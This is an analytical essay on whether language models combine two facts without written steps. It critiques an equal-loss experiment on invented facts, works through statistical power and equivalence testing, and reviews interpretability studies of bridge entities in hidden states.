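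They also acknowledged that the data might do too little to make the model learn the general method of combining facts, though they doubted that pretraining data does better. Earlier research on small models had found that the ratio of two-hop to one-hop facts involving an entity is crucial to whether a model learns to combine them or memorises the combinations. In this data, each bridge entity appears in only one triplet, so it takes part in two one-hop facts and one two-hop fact.

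Another problem is that the held-out facts never appear in two-hop examples during training, since the design reserves those questions for the test. A researcher who commented on the 2025 post by Balesni and colleagues described experiments with synthetic data in which a model could combine two facts only if the first had already been used as the first half of one two-hop question and the second as the second half of another. The held-out facts about Russ and Hay would meet neither condition. Keeping these facts out of two-hop training makes a positive result convincing, but it also makes a negative result more likely.

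The fourth step, that any internal combining would raise the probability of the correct answers, has no control. The experimenters would need a model already known from other evidence to combine facts internally, and would have to show that its loss was lower on correct answers than on shuffled ones. The closest they had were models that learned both facts from the same document, which did have lower loss on the correct answers. But those models might simply have linked the person's name to a city that appeared a few words later.

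This gap in the argument matters more for claim (b) than for claim (a). For claim (a), about the model's answers, the fourth step is close to true by definition, except when improvements on some questions offset declines on others. For claim (b), about internal steps such as retrieving Hay, it is an assumption. The experiments also included attempts to train such internal steps directly, which did not get the models to answer, but equal losses can't distinguish a network that never retrieved the bridge entity from one that retrieved it without improving its answers.

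The fifth step, that the model gives both sets of answers about the same probability, is based on the loss curves. For Llama, the plot shows the standard error across three runs around the average. The paper describes the curves as "nearly identical" but doesn't report the size of the difference or say how large a difference would matter. There could still be a small effect even if the curves look the same on a plot.

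The most celebrated feature of the design is its use of invented facts, which prevent a model from scoring well by memory. For that reason, the paper calls above-chance performance "undeniable evidence" of latent reasoning. The argument from equal losses doesn't use this feature, which only protects against mistaking memory for reasoning when a model succeeds. When a model fails, the invented facts make the result harder to interpret, because the failure may have come from the way the model learned them.

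### From these models to language models in general

In 2024 Balesni and colleagues generalized beyond the models they had trained, writing that the results suggest "LLMs lack a general capability for latent two-hop reasoning". They called this supposed limitation the Two-Hop Curse. The name recalls the Reversal Curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that run from B to A. They hedged in places, calling the curse a conjecture and writing that the findings "hint at the possibility" of a fundamental limitation.

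The paper's support for the wider claim came partly from a test of nine leading models of the time on questions about real facts. Without a chain of thought, the models scored zero in more than half of the question categories. They sometimes succeeded in the rest, but the paper suggested that these successes may have come from shortcuts or from facts that had appeared together in pretraining documents. That suspicion was reasonable, but it made the theory hard to refute with real facts, because failures counted as evidence for it and successes could be explained in other ways.

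They also anticipated the objection that would later matter most, that facts learned in a brief fine-tuning might behave differently from facts learned in pretraining. They replied that the Reversal Curse appears both in models that learned natural text in pretraining and in models fine-tuned on invented facts, so the two kinds of knowledge probably have similar representations. This shows that one limitation carries over from fine-tuning to pretraining, but it gives much less reason to think that another does.

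### The 2025 revision

For the revised paper, Balesni and colleagues ran the experiment that could settle this. They combined an invented fact with a real one that the model already knew from pretraining, and some models could then answer the two-hop question directly. In the new abstract, they concluded that language models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning". They used the same standard of evidence as in 2024, when they had promised to treat above-chance performance on controlled questions as proof, but this time they had a positive result.

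In the post that accompanied the revision, Balesni and colleagues still reported their original finding that models "completely fail" to combine two facts learned separately in fine-tuning unless they write out the steps. But they no longer concluded from this that models are generally unable to combine facts without writing out the steps. A single clear success is enough to refute that conclusion, and repeated failures with one kind of fact don't show that models would fail with another.

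The new version therefore warns about two opposite mistakes. In a spurious success, a model answers from memory or by a shortcut, and the researcher mistakes this for reasoning. The 2024 paper's experiments were already designed to avoid that. The new version also warns of "spurious failures", which may come from artificial experiments that have little in common with how developers train leading models. It gives the paper's own fully synthetic result as an example that could mislead readers. Later tests on real facts support this second warning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions directly.

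The revision also raised a problem for Balesni and colleagues' 2024 explanation, which blamed a mismatch between the internal state that produces the word "Hay" and the one needed to look up a fact about Hay. If this mismatch generally affected facts that a model learns separately, it should block real facts as well as invented ones. When a commenter asked why it doesn't, they answered that they had no good explanation. Hay appears in only two facts, one about a marriage and one about a birthplace, and they guessed that a bridge entity may need to appear in many facts, in both positions, or in other two-hop questions before a model can use it this way.

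One of the authors wrote in the same discussion that they had started the project expecting to find something like the Reversal Curse. The author was replying to someone who thought they were now too quick to dismiss simple question-answering experiments, and granted that they might have "over-updated a bit" after unexpected results.

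## How small an effect can nearly equal losses hide?

Balesni and colleagues could have missed a gap between their two nearly identical loss curves. How large a gap depends on how many questions there are, how much the model's probabilities vary for unrelated reasons, and whether the model favours many correct answers slightly or a few strongly. Their paper doesn't list losses for individual questions, so any estimate must use assumed values.

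### When loss moves and accuracy doesn't

Imagine a model that gives every correct city twice the probability it would give without any information about the pairing. The loss gap is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats. (Strictly it is 242/243 of that, because the correct answers are also part of the table that supplies the baseline.)

The effect on accuracy depends on the probabilities of the other cities. If the model otherwise gave all 243 cities the same probability, doubling the correct city's probability would always put it first, and accuracy would rise to 100%. But a real model gives some cities higher probabilities for irrelevant reasons. Suppose the logarithms of its probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 nats, so that about a sixth of the cities get more than seven times the typical probability. The top city then usually has a few hundred times the typical probability,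 and doubling seldom lifts the correct city above it. On these assumptions, the expected number of correct answers rises from 1 to about 2.5.

Someone counting correct answers would probably miss this improvement. Luck alone produces three or more correct answers in about 8% of tests and four or more in about 2%, so four is the lowest count that is significant at the usual 5% level. The improved model would get four or more right in only about a quarter of tests, and none right in 8%.

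Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general reason to prefer probabilities. Reading them directly removes the noise from sampling an answer. Always taking the model's top answer, as Balesni and colleagues did when measuring accuracy, also removes that noise, but it rounds the score on every question to right or wrong. In Miller's example, a true/false test where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rounding triples the variance of the scores.

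### A few good answers among 243 questions

Now suppose that a model answers 5% of the questions (about 12) with a probability of 0.9 and guesses evenly on the rest. Its correct loss is

0.05 × 0.105 + 0.95 × 5.493 = 5.22

On the questions the model can answer, it leaves a total probability of only 0.1 for the other 242 cities, so a shuffled answer there usually has a loss of 7.79 nats. The average shuffled loss is therefore 5.61 nats, and the gap is 0.38 (before rounding). Each question answered this well adds only 0.03 nats to the gap. If the model can answer 1% of the questions, which is two or three of them, the gap is 0.08 nats. That would be little more than 1% of the height of the published plot of Llama and Qwen, whose axis is labelled from 4 to 10 nats.

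A gap of 0.08 could also come from a model that makes every correct answer about 8% more probable. We can tell this apart from two or three confident correct answers by looking at the individual questions, but not from the mean. Suppose a model is confident on just two questions and right on both. The chance of that would be 1 in 58,806 if it had picked two different cities at random. Two correct answers would mean little if the model had answered all 243 questions confidently, because it would get about one right by luck.

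Accuracy is the better measure here because a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on 12 of the 243 questions scores about 5%, even if its loss gap is small. Llama scored zero, and a model with a true success rate of 1.2% would get at least one question right about 95% of the time. So if Llama's equal losses hide an effect, it is more likely to be a slight preference for the correct answer on many questions than a strong preference on a dozen.

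### How much noise is in the gap?

Even a model that has never combined two facts will rarely have a gap of exactly zero. It may associate "Russ" with "Showing" a little more than with other cities, and "Virgin" with "Active" a little less, for reasons unrelated to who married whom. The gap is the average of the remainders D(i,i), one for each question. If the remainders have a standard deviation of σ over n independent questions, the standard error of the gap (its typical error from chance) is σ/√n, which is 0.13 nats when σ is 2 nats and n is 243.

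An effect has to be a good deal larger than the standard error before a test will find it reliably. Miller derives the smallest effect that a test detects with a chosen probability, called its power. When there is no noise from sampling answers, the formula comes to

smallest detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n

The multiple of 2.8 standard errors is the sum of 1.96, which sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and 0.84, which sets the power at 80%. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the same multiple to find how small a change in a model's behaviour a set of test questions can detect. For the two-hop test, 2.8 standard errors is 0.36 nats, which means correct answers are 43% more probable on average (in the geometric mean). Doubling the probability of every correct answer would produce a gap of 0.69 nats, which is more than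 five standard errors, so a test of the gap would almost never miss it.

The value of σ matters as much as the number of questions:

| Questions | Smallest detectable gap if σ = 1 | If σ = 2 | If σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 1.53 |
| 243 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many questions. The model that can answer 1% of the questions has a gap of 0.08, which would take about 5,000 questions to detect. A few strong successes are also harder to detect than the table suggests, because they increase the spread. If the model that answers 5% of the questions also has background variation with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the total standard deviation is about 2.6, and a test on 243 questions would miss its gap of 0.38 more than a third of the time.

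These problems are common in language-model research. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing evaluation results. The library includes a power calculator because earlier research found that standard-size test sets are too small to reliably detect many of the effects that papers report as significant.

The standard error that Balesni and colleagues plotted for Llama measures how much the loss varied between three training runs. Because all three were tested on the same questions, it doesn't measure how much the loss might differ with another 243 couples.

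### The earlier test in the Reversal Curse paper

Berglund and colleagues had run a more formal version of the comparison a year earlier. They tested whether GPT-3 models that had learned statements with the name first would give a higher probability to the correct name than to a random one when given the description. For each of the 30 facts, they averaged the log-probability of the correct name over 10 prompts that were not in the training data, and did the same for a randomly chosen incorrect name. This gave them 30 averages for correct names and 30 for random ones.

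They compared the two sets with a paired t-test and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The t-test takes the difference in loss between the correct and the random name for each fact and tests whether the mean difference is zero. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't use the pairing and measures the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. With 30 values in each set, that difference has to exceed a third to be significant. Three training runs at each of four model sizes gave 12 comparisons, and neither test was significant at the 5% level in any of them.

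With 30 facts and the same assumed spread of 2 nats, the t-test would have 80% power only if the true difference were about 1 nat, which would make the correct name almost three times as probable as the random one. The actual spread, calculated from the published means and p-values, was about 3 nats in a typical run. That raises the detectable difference to at least 1.5 nats, or a factor of more than four.

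The data can still exclude smaller effects than this if the observed difference happens to fall well below zero. Four of the runs show how much this varies:

| GPT-3 run | Correct minus random, in nats | p-value of t-test | Implied spread | Largest advantage for the correct name not excluded at 5% (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, first | −0.99 | 0.11 | 3.3 | about 0 |
| 6.7B, third | −0.94 | 0.07 | 2.7 | none |
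| 175B, second | −0.70 | 0.66 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| 175B, third | +0.28 | 0.62 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

None of the four runs found a significant effect. The first two rule out all but a very small positive effect, but the second run of the largest model doesn't rule out that the correct name is seven times as probable as a shuffled one.

The random name scored higher than the correct one in 11 of the 12 runs, by about half a nat on average over all 12. The runs share the same 30 facts, so they aren't 11 separate pieces of evidence, but the pattern suggests that the baseline may have been too high. The random names came from the fine-tuning set, which also included people whose descriptions came before their names, so the model had learned to produce those names after a description. If some of the random names belonged to these people, they would have had an advantage unrelated to the question. Shuffling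 the 30 correct names among their own descriptions would have cancelled this advantage.

### What more shuffles can and can't do

A permutation test, which judges the correct loss against many shuffles, doesn't need to assume a bell curve. Suppose that b of m shuffles give a loss as low as the correct loss or lower. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that the p-value should be

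p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

and not b/m, which many programs report. The simpler formula can give a p-value of exactly zero, although the true pairing is itself one of the possible arrangements. With 19 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and with 9,999 it is 0.0001.

More shuffles also make the baseline more precise, but only up to a point. Suppose that σ is 2 and the experimenter has 243 questions. If a single shuffle supplies the baseline, its own noise adds to that of the correct loss, and the smallest detectable gap is 0.51 nats. Averaging ten shuffles brings it down to 0.38. The exact average over all possible shuffles brings it to 0.36, and there it stays. What remains is the noise in how the model happens to treat these 243 correct pairs, and only new questions can average that out. (The comparison by Balesni and colleagues could be anywhere in this range.)

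Measuring the losses many times during training doesn't solve this problem either. If the two curves agree at 50 points, those aren't 50 independent confirmations, because every point uses the same questions and the model changes little from one point to the next.

### Why new wordings aren't new questions

Balesni and colleagues had 30 templates for each kind of question, so an experimenter could test each of the 243 held-out couples in 30 wordings. This would give 7,290 losses, and treating them as independent would shrink the standard error from 0.13 to 0.02. But if the model happens to associate Russ with Showing, it will probably do so in most wordings. With k wordings per question and a correlation of ρ between wordings of the same question, the standard error is

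σ × √[(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/(nk)]

If ρ is 0.5, the 30 wordings bring the standard error to 0.09, the same as about 470 questions with one wording each would give.

Miller found the same problem in ordinary evaluations. One mathematics test he examined has 250 problems, each in several languages, for 2,500 questions in all. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, while treating each problem and its translations as one cluster gave 1.62. Kaplan tested most questions in six paraphrases and estimated the error by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. Berglund and colleagues also avoided the mistake by averaging over 10 prompts before running the t-test, which left one data point per fact.

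In a smaller experiment in their paper, they trained Llama-7b on 30 wordings of a single invented fact by adjusting a short learned prompt and leaving the model's weights unchanged. They then compared its loss on 10 reversed questions with its loss when the same answer followed descriptions of other people. The two losses were very similar over 10 training runs. However, all 10 questions and all 10 runs concern the same fact, and the result could have been different for another name and description.

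### Showing that a gap is small

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too weak to find one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call reporting such a result as "no effect" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. They recommend an equivalence test to support a claim of no meaningful effect. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data exclude effects at least that large in either direction. If the data do exclude them, the researcher can treat the effect as practically zero.

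Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that the two tests are equivalent to checking a confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If the 90% interval lies within the chosen bounds, the researcher can reject larger effects at the 5% level. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on only one side. Lakens distinguishes four possible outcomes, and imaginary two-hop results can illustrate them. Suppose the smallest gap of interest is 0.4 nats, which makes the correct answers about 50% more probable, and σ is 2.

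| Questions | Observed gap | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Within ±0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 243 | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | No | Yes |
| 30 | 0.05 | −0.55 to 0.65 | No | No |
| 243 | 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.81 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |

The first two results have the same measured gap, and an ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either. But the second, unlike the first, doesn't rule out a large true gap. In the last result, the model does favour the correct answers, but by less than the experimenter had decided would matter.

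*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tests whether language models that differ in how they route text to specialised parts of the network have equivalent losses. Five of the ten pairs of models had equivalent losses within a margin of 0.02, and all ten did within 0.03. The test also detected a loss 0.033 lower in a model with a different kind of router, so the agreement among the others did not come from an insensitive measurement.

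For the two-hop test, the difficult part is choosing the bound. A bound of 0.69 nats, which corresponds to doubling the correct answers' probability, is easy to test. If σ is 2, any observed gap between −0.48 and 0.48 nats would exclude an effect that large. The axis labels on the plot of Llama's three runs span only 1 nat, so a gap of 0.48 would be obvious. Llama's nearly identical curves therefore rule out a general doubling, unless σ is much larger than 2.

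But "complete failure" is a stronger claim than that. If a model that can answer 1% of the questions has not failed completely, the bound has to be about 0.08. Lakens's sample-size formula, with 80% power and a true gap of zero, then requires more than 5,000 questions. With 243 questions, the narrowest bound the test could establish with the same power is about 0.38.

The right bound depends on what the result is for. The difference between a probability of 1/243 and 2/243 for the correct city hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a model can do without written steps in practice. But even a small preference for the correct city, if reliable, supports claim (a), that the model's answers reflect the right combination of facts.

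Researchers who don't want to choose a bound can report the narrowest one their data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for a null result about whether models can report on their own computation. For the loss gap, the narrowest bound is the size of the observed gap plus 1.645 standard errors, or 0.26 in the first row of the table. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns against calling such a result equivalence, since any experiment, however noisy, will support some bound. It uses these bounds to state which effects the data exclude, and calls a result inconclusive if the bound is too wide to be useful.

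The experimenter can also reasonably test the upper bound alone, because latent reasoning would normally make the gap positive. Lakens allows this, and the corresponding one-sided test for a positive gap lowers the smallest detectable gap from 0.36 to 0.32. The experimenter should choose both the direction and the bound before seeing the losses. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether compressed models perform as well as the originals, commits in advance: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

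### Planting an effect to see whether the test finds it

All these calculations depend on an assumed spread, and an experimenter can check them by creating an effect of known size. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) did this for a related test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. To find out whether a model had seen a benchmark in pretraining, they compared the log-probability of its questions in their published order and in shuffled orders. They measured the test's sensitivity by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten benchmarks, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. The test detected every benchmark that appeared at least 10 times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice.

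To find out how large a real effect has to be before the curves visibly separate in a two-hop experiment, the researcher could train a copy of the model on the direct answers to 12 of the 243 held-out questions, then compare the losses on correct and shuffled answers across all 243. Training on those 12 answers for longer or shorter would vary the strength of the effect. A second copy, trained on 12 wrong pairings, would show how often the comparison detects an effect that isn't there. The first copy would have memorised its answers rather than reasoned them out, but both affect the loss gap in the same way.

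## Can a model take internal steps that the comparison does not register?

Planting memorised answers in a model tests whether the comparison can detect cities that the model favours, but not whether a model reasoning internally would favour the right ones. The argument from equal losses depends on the assumption that it would, which could be wrong in two ways. The network might retrieve Hay when it processes "Russ's spouse" but not use it, so Showing becomes no more likely. Or it might combine facts and arrive at the wrong city. In both cases the two losses could be nearly equal even if claim (b), that the network computes an intermediate step, is true.

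### The logit lens and activation patching

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state, and updates it at every layer. After the last layer, a fixed calculation converts the final token's state into a raw score (a logit) for each possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same calculation to a state from an earlier layer. If the state at "spouse" in layer 12 gives "Hay" a high probability, the network has very likely retrieved Hay by that layer.

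The logit lens finds information only in the form that the last layer uses to produce a word. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives implausible predictions for some models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, its output is hard to interpret because different layers may represent the same thing differently. So the network may still hold Hay in another form if the logit lens doesn't find it.

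Activation patching tests how the rest of the network uses a hidden state. The experimenter runs the model and saves a hidden state, then runs the model again, replaces a state with the saved one, and observes how the output changes.

What a patch can show depends on where the saved state comes from. If it comes from a sentence about Hay, writing it into the question about Russ supplies the spouse's identity. A correct answer then shows that the model can do the second hop, but not that it had done the first. If the state comes from the model's own processing of the same question, the patch adds no new information, so a correct answer suggests that the model already had the information it needed, but in the wrong place.

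### A bridge that arrives too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) moved a model's own states around in this way. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They tested six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families and discarded questions that a model could answer without the first entity (here, the song) or the first relation (here, "performer"). They then selected between 202 and 595 questions per model that the model got wrong even though it completed each of the two facts correctly on its own.

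The study read the hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state into a new prompt and has the model describe what it represents. At the end of phrases such as "the performer of Imagine", this method found the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of the questions that the models got wrong, depending on the model, and in 46% to 75% of those they got right. So the models often seem to have identified John Lennon without going on to produce Yoko Ono.

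Biran and colleagues think that this happens because the first hop finishes too late. The final token of the question has to collect information about the bridge entity and look up the second fact in the layers that are left. If the network identifies John Lennon only after the final token has collected its information, or after the layers that store facts about his marriage, it can't complete the second hop. The averages support this for some models but not for others:

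| Model | Layer where bridge first appears: right answers | Wrong answers | Layer where information first moves to the final token: right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 11.2 | 9.3 |

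LLaMA 3 8B fits the explanation best. The bridge appears before information moves on when the model answers correctly, and after when it fails. The same reversal occurs in LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 70B but not in the other three models. The last two columns are not quite comparable, because one way of detecting the movement was to block it and see what changed. For right answers, the block had to make the answer wrong, while for wrong answers any change in the text counted. Such a change is easier to produce, which could make the movement seem earlier for wrong answers.

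They then took a state from a later layer, wrote it back into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the model continue. This back-patching lets the network process what it has retrieved through some of its layers again. It corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token.

Those figures are an upper limit, because a question counted as rescued if any combination of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 ways to move a state to an earlier layer. With that many attempts, some may succeed merely by disturbing a model that already ranked the right answer a close second. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since only some of the patches work and nobody knows in advance which.

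A comparison of losses may also have registered some of these steps. The experiment selected questions by accuracy, but a model whose top answer is wrong can still have a lower loss on correct answers than on shuffled ones. Patchscopes found the correct final answer in the last token's states in 33% to 65% of the failed cases.

Unused internal steps may become more common as models grow. Yang and colleagues found that evidence for the first hop became clearly stronger with model size, but evidence for the second hop did not.

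### Does the bridge have to come first?

A network may represent the bridge entity without using it as a step towards the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions that combine two, three or four real facts. If the models worked through the hops in order, the first bridge entity should become readable in an earlier layer than the final answer. On four-hop questions, Llama 3 showed the opposite order on average. The answer became readable at the final token at about layer 4, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject between layers 5 and 6.

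For two-hop questions, the bridge appeared at about layer 5 on average and the answer at about layer 10, which is the expected order. But in 37% of the individual two-hop questions where both were readable, the answer appeared first. That share rose to 46% for three-hop questions and 70% for four-hop questions. The model answered all of these questions correctly.

Liu and colleagues propose that a network recalls many related things at once in its early layers, including possible answers, and selects among them later. On this view, back-patching works because it strengthens an early recall of the answer, so the answers it corrects aren't evidence that the model identified the bridge entity too late.

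Their measurements have some of the same weaknesses as those they challenge. They warn that when Patchscopes reads early layers, it can produce common names, such as countries and cities, by coincidence, which would make an answer seem to appear too soon. Filtering out the least relevant descriptions did not remove the inversion for four-hop questions. Real facts also allow a direct association between the subject and the answer, which the training data for Russ and Showing rule out. The challenge therefore weakens the case that a readable bridge entity is a step in reasoning, but it gives less reason to expect a hidden shortcut for invented facts than for real ones.

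### When both facts are new

The experiments so far used facts that the models had learned in pretraining. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, came closer to the case of Russ and Hay by fine-tuning models on both facts. The facts were real but obscure, drawn from medicine and academic publishing, and the models knew at most 6% of them beforehand. For example, a model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and then had to say which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo.

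After training on 1,000 medical facts, six models recalled about 99% of them but answered only 8% to 18% of the two-hop questions. Dai and colleagues then copied each model's own state for the named item ("embryo") from one layer to another. When they used the best pair of layers for each question, accuracy rose to between 32% and 54%. On the academic facts, it rose from 5–8% to 18–31%.

These too are best-case figures. A control tested whether any disturbance would have helped by writing in the state from an unrelated question, which brought accuracy to only 15% to 21% in the four models tested. This control is limited because the unrelated state was written only into the layer it came from. For a model with 36 layers, that allows 36 attempts per question, against nearly 1,300 for the model's own states. A better control used about 500 training runs in which a Qwen model had memorised the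 facts but never answered the two-hop question. Patching at the named item rescued 64% of the answers, compared with 14% at a random token.

Timing gives further evidence of a step that the output doesn't reflect. In another set of runs, each on the facts for a single question, some models eventually learned to answer. When they had just memorised the facts, moving a state between layers already produced the right answer in 73% of these runs for Llama and 63% for Qwen. Without that change, the models answered correctly in only 12% and 5% of the runs. An accuracy test at that point would usually have recorded a failure, although the model only needed to use what it already had in another layer.

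Dai and colleagues disagree with the explanation that the first hop finishes too late. In their models, states from early layers helped as much as states from late ones, as long as the patch put them in the middle of the network. They conclude that fine-tuning stores a fact in layers where the model can recite it, but not in the middle layers, where the model combines facts. Once the model recites the fact correctly, the training loss is close to zero, so training doesn't move the fact any further.

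They turned this into a training method. While the model learned the one-hop facts, an extra loss pulled the named item's state at the network's midpoint towards its state three-quarters of the way through. Without patching or two-hop examples, accuracy on the two-hop questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with a similar gain in a smaller Qwen model and smaller gains in two Llama models. This result doesn't depend on picking the best layers for each question afterwards. But the improved models still fail on more than four-fifths of the questions. Because the experiments measured accuracy, they also don't show whether the untreated models had a loss gap.

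### Two attempts to make Llama use the bridge

Balesni and colleagues tested related explanations on the model and facts from their main experiment and found evidence against them. They first tested whether Llama had stored the facts in the wrong order. They reasoned that if facts are stored in random layers, about half of all pairs should be in the right order by chance. If order were the only obstacle, accuracy should then have been about 50%, but it was zero.

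They then forced the facts into the right order by teaching Llama the marriages while changing only layers 0 to 12, and the birthplaces while changing only layers 12 to 24. In a third stage they trained all 32 layers on the two-hop examples. They went through the three stages twice so that the model would not forget its earlier training. The loss on the held-out two-hop answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. That drop is evidence of a gap only if the shuffled loss stayed where it was. Training in stages also made Llama worse at one-hop questions and at reasoning in writing, so the test was imperfect, but the result still makes it unlikely that the order of the facts was the main obstacle.

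Their other intervention targeted the bridge entity itself. During training on two-hop questions, they added a second loss to the usual one:

total loss = language-modelling loss + c × auxiliary loss

The auxiliary loss depended on the layer 10 state at the last token of the bridge entity's description. One version used the logit lens's loss on the bridge entity's name, which trained the model to make "Hay" readable at "Russ's spouse". The other trained the state to resemble the input embedding of "Hay". The weight c was 0.01 for the first version and 0.1 for the second, the best values tried.

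The auxiliary loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on held-out ones. For the logit-lens version, the held-out loss was around 10 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for the right spouse. The model had learned to represent the spouses of the people in its two-hop examples but not those of anyone else, although it could name the other spouses when asked directly. Accuracy on the two-hop questions did not improve.

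This is the closest the equal-loss experiment comes to testing claim (b) directly. It suggests that Llama did not retrieve Hay and then fail to use it, at least not in layer 10 and in a form that either auxiliary loss could detect. It leaves open whether Hay was present in another layer or form. Balesni and colleagues point out that their auxiliary losses reward the model for representing the bridge entity, but not for using it to look up another fact. They considered a loss that would reward its use, but it would require second derivatives, which are hard to compute when training is split across many processors.

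### A confident wrong answer

The premise also fails if the model combines facts but gets the wrong answer. In the earlier test with three questions, a model that always favoured a particular wrong city had a gap of −0.69 nats. With 243 cities, the same behaviour leaves almost no gap.

Suppose that for each question the model gives one wrong city a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 242 cities, including the correct one. Then

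correct loss = −ln(0.1/242) = 7.79

A random shuffle assigns the favoured wrong city to its question only once in 243 times, at a loss of 0.11 nats. Otherwise the loss is 7.79 again, so

average shuffled loss = (1 × 0.11 + 242 × 7.79)/243 = 7.76

The gap is −0.03 nats. If each city is the favourite for one question, about 37% of shuffles assign no question its favourite, and the loss on those shuffles exactly equals the loss on the correct answers. With 243 questions, no significance test could distinguish this model's gap from zero.

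The level of the losses does distinguish it from a model that has no idea. Even guessing gives 5.49 nats, and this model is more than 2 nats above that on both measures:

| Probability on one wrong city | Correct loss | Average shuffled loss | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even guess | 5.49 | 5.49 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.59 | 5.58 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 6.18 | 6.16 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 | 7.79 | 7.76 | −0.03 |
| 0.99 | 10.09 | 10.05 | −0.04 |

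The loss also rises when the model puts probability on words outside the 243 valid answers. Restricting the output to those answers shows whether this is the cause, because the loss then returns to 5.49 if the model guesses evenly among the valid cities but stays at 7.79 if it is confidently wrong about them.

The labels on the plot of Llama's losses run from 5.4 to 6.4 nats, so Llama can't have given a wrong city a probability of 0.9 on most of the questions, but it could have given one a probability of 0.5 every time. An experimenter with the model can check this by looking at the probability of its top answer.

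Confidence could come from a chance association, so it isn't evidence of reasoning on its own. To recognise a reasoning error, the experimenter has to predict which wrong answer it would produce. For example, a model that mistakes Ha for Russ's spouse should answer with Ha's birthplace, Active. The experimenter can then repeat the comparison with the predicted wrong answers in place of the correct ones. A lower loss on these than on shuffled answers would show that the mistakes follow a pattern.

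### Answers that follow the old fact

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports mistakes with this pattern. Shi fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on altered versions of real facts, then asked questions that combine an altered fact with one from the model's earlier training. For example, after training on the claim that gelato comes from Portugal, Qwen2.5 still gave Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated.

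The models could state 97% to 100% of the new facts, and before fine-tuning they knew 86% to 91% of the second facts. But after ordinary fine-tuning, they answered about 30% of 213 questions of this kind correctly. The same models had answered 51% to 54% correctly with the original facts.

Rome would be the right answer if gelato still came from Italy. The model may have combined the old fact with Italy's capital, or it may simply associate gelato with Rome. To tell these apart, Shi examined the hidden states. For each question, he compared the state at the end of the phrase describing the bridge entity with the original model's states for the names of the old and new entities in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". In layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the state was closer to the new entity in 23% of the questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% after. For most questions, the network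 still represented the old entity when it looked up the second fact.

He then replaced that state with the original model's state for the new entity and changed nothing else. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on how he had fine-tuned it, to 54–55%. Llama 3 reached 35–45% and Qwen3 reached 45–51%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. He always patched a preselected layer, so these gains don't come from trying hundreds of combinations.

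However, the patch supplies the answer to the first hop. It shows that the fine-tuned model can still look up the second fact when given the right entity in a usable form. It doesn't show that the model had identified the new entity and left it unused, and the distances suggest that in most cases the model hadn't identified it.

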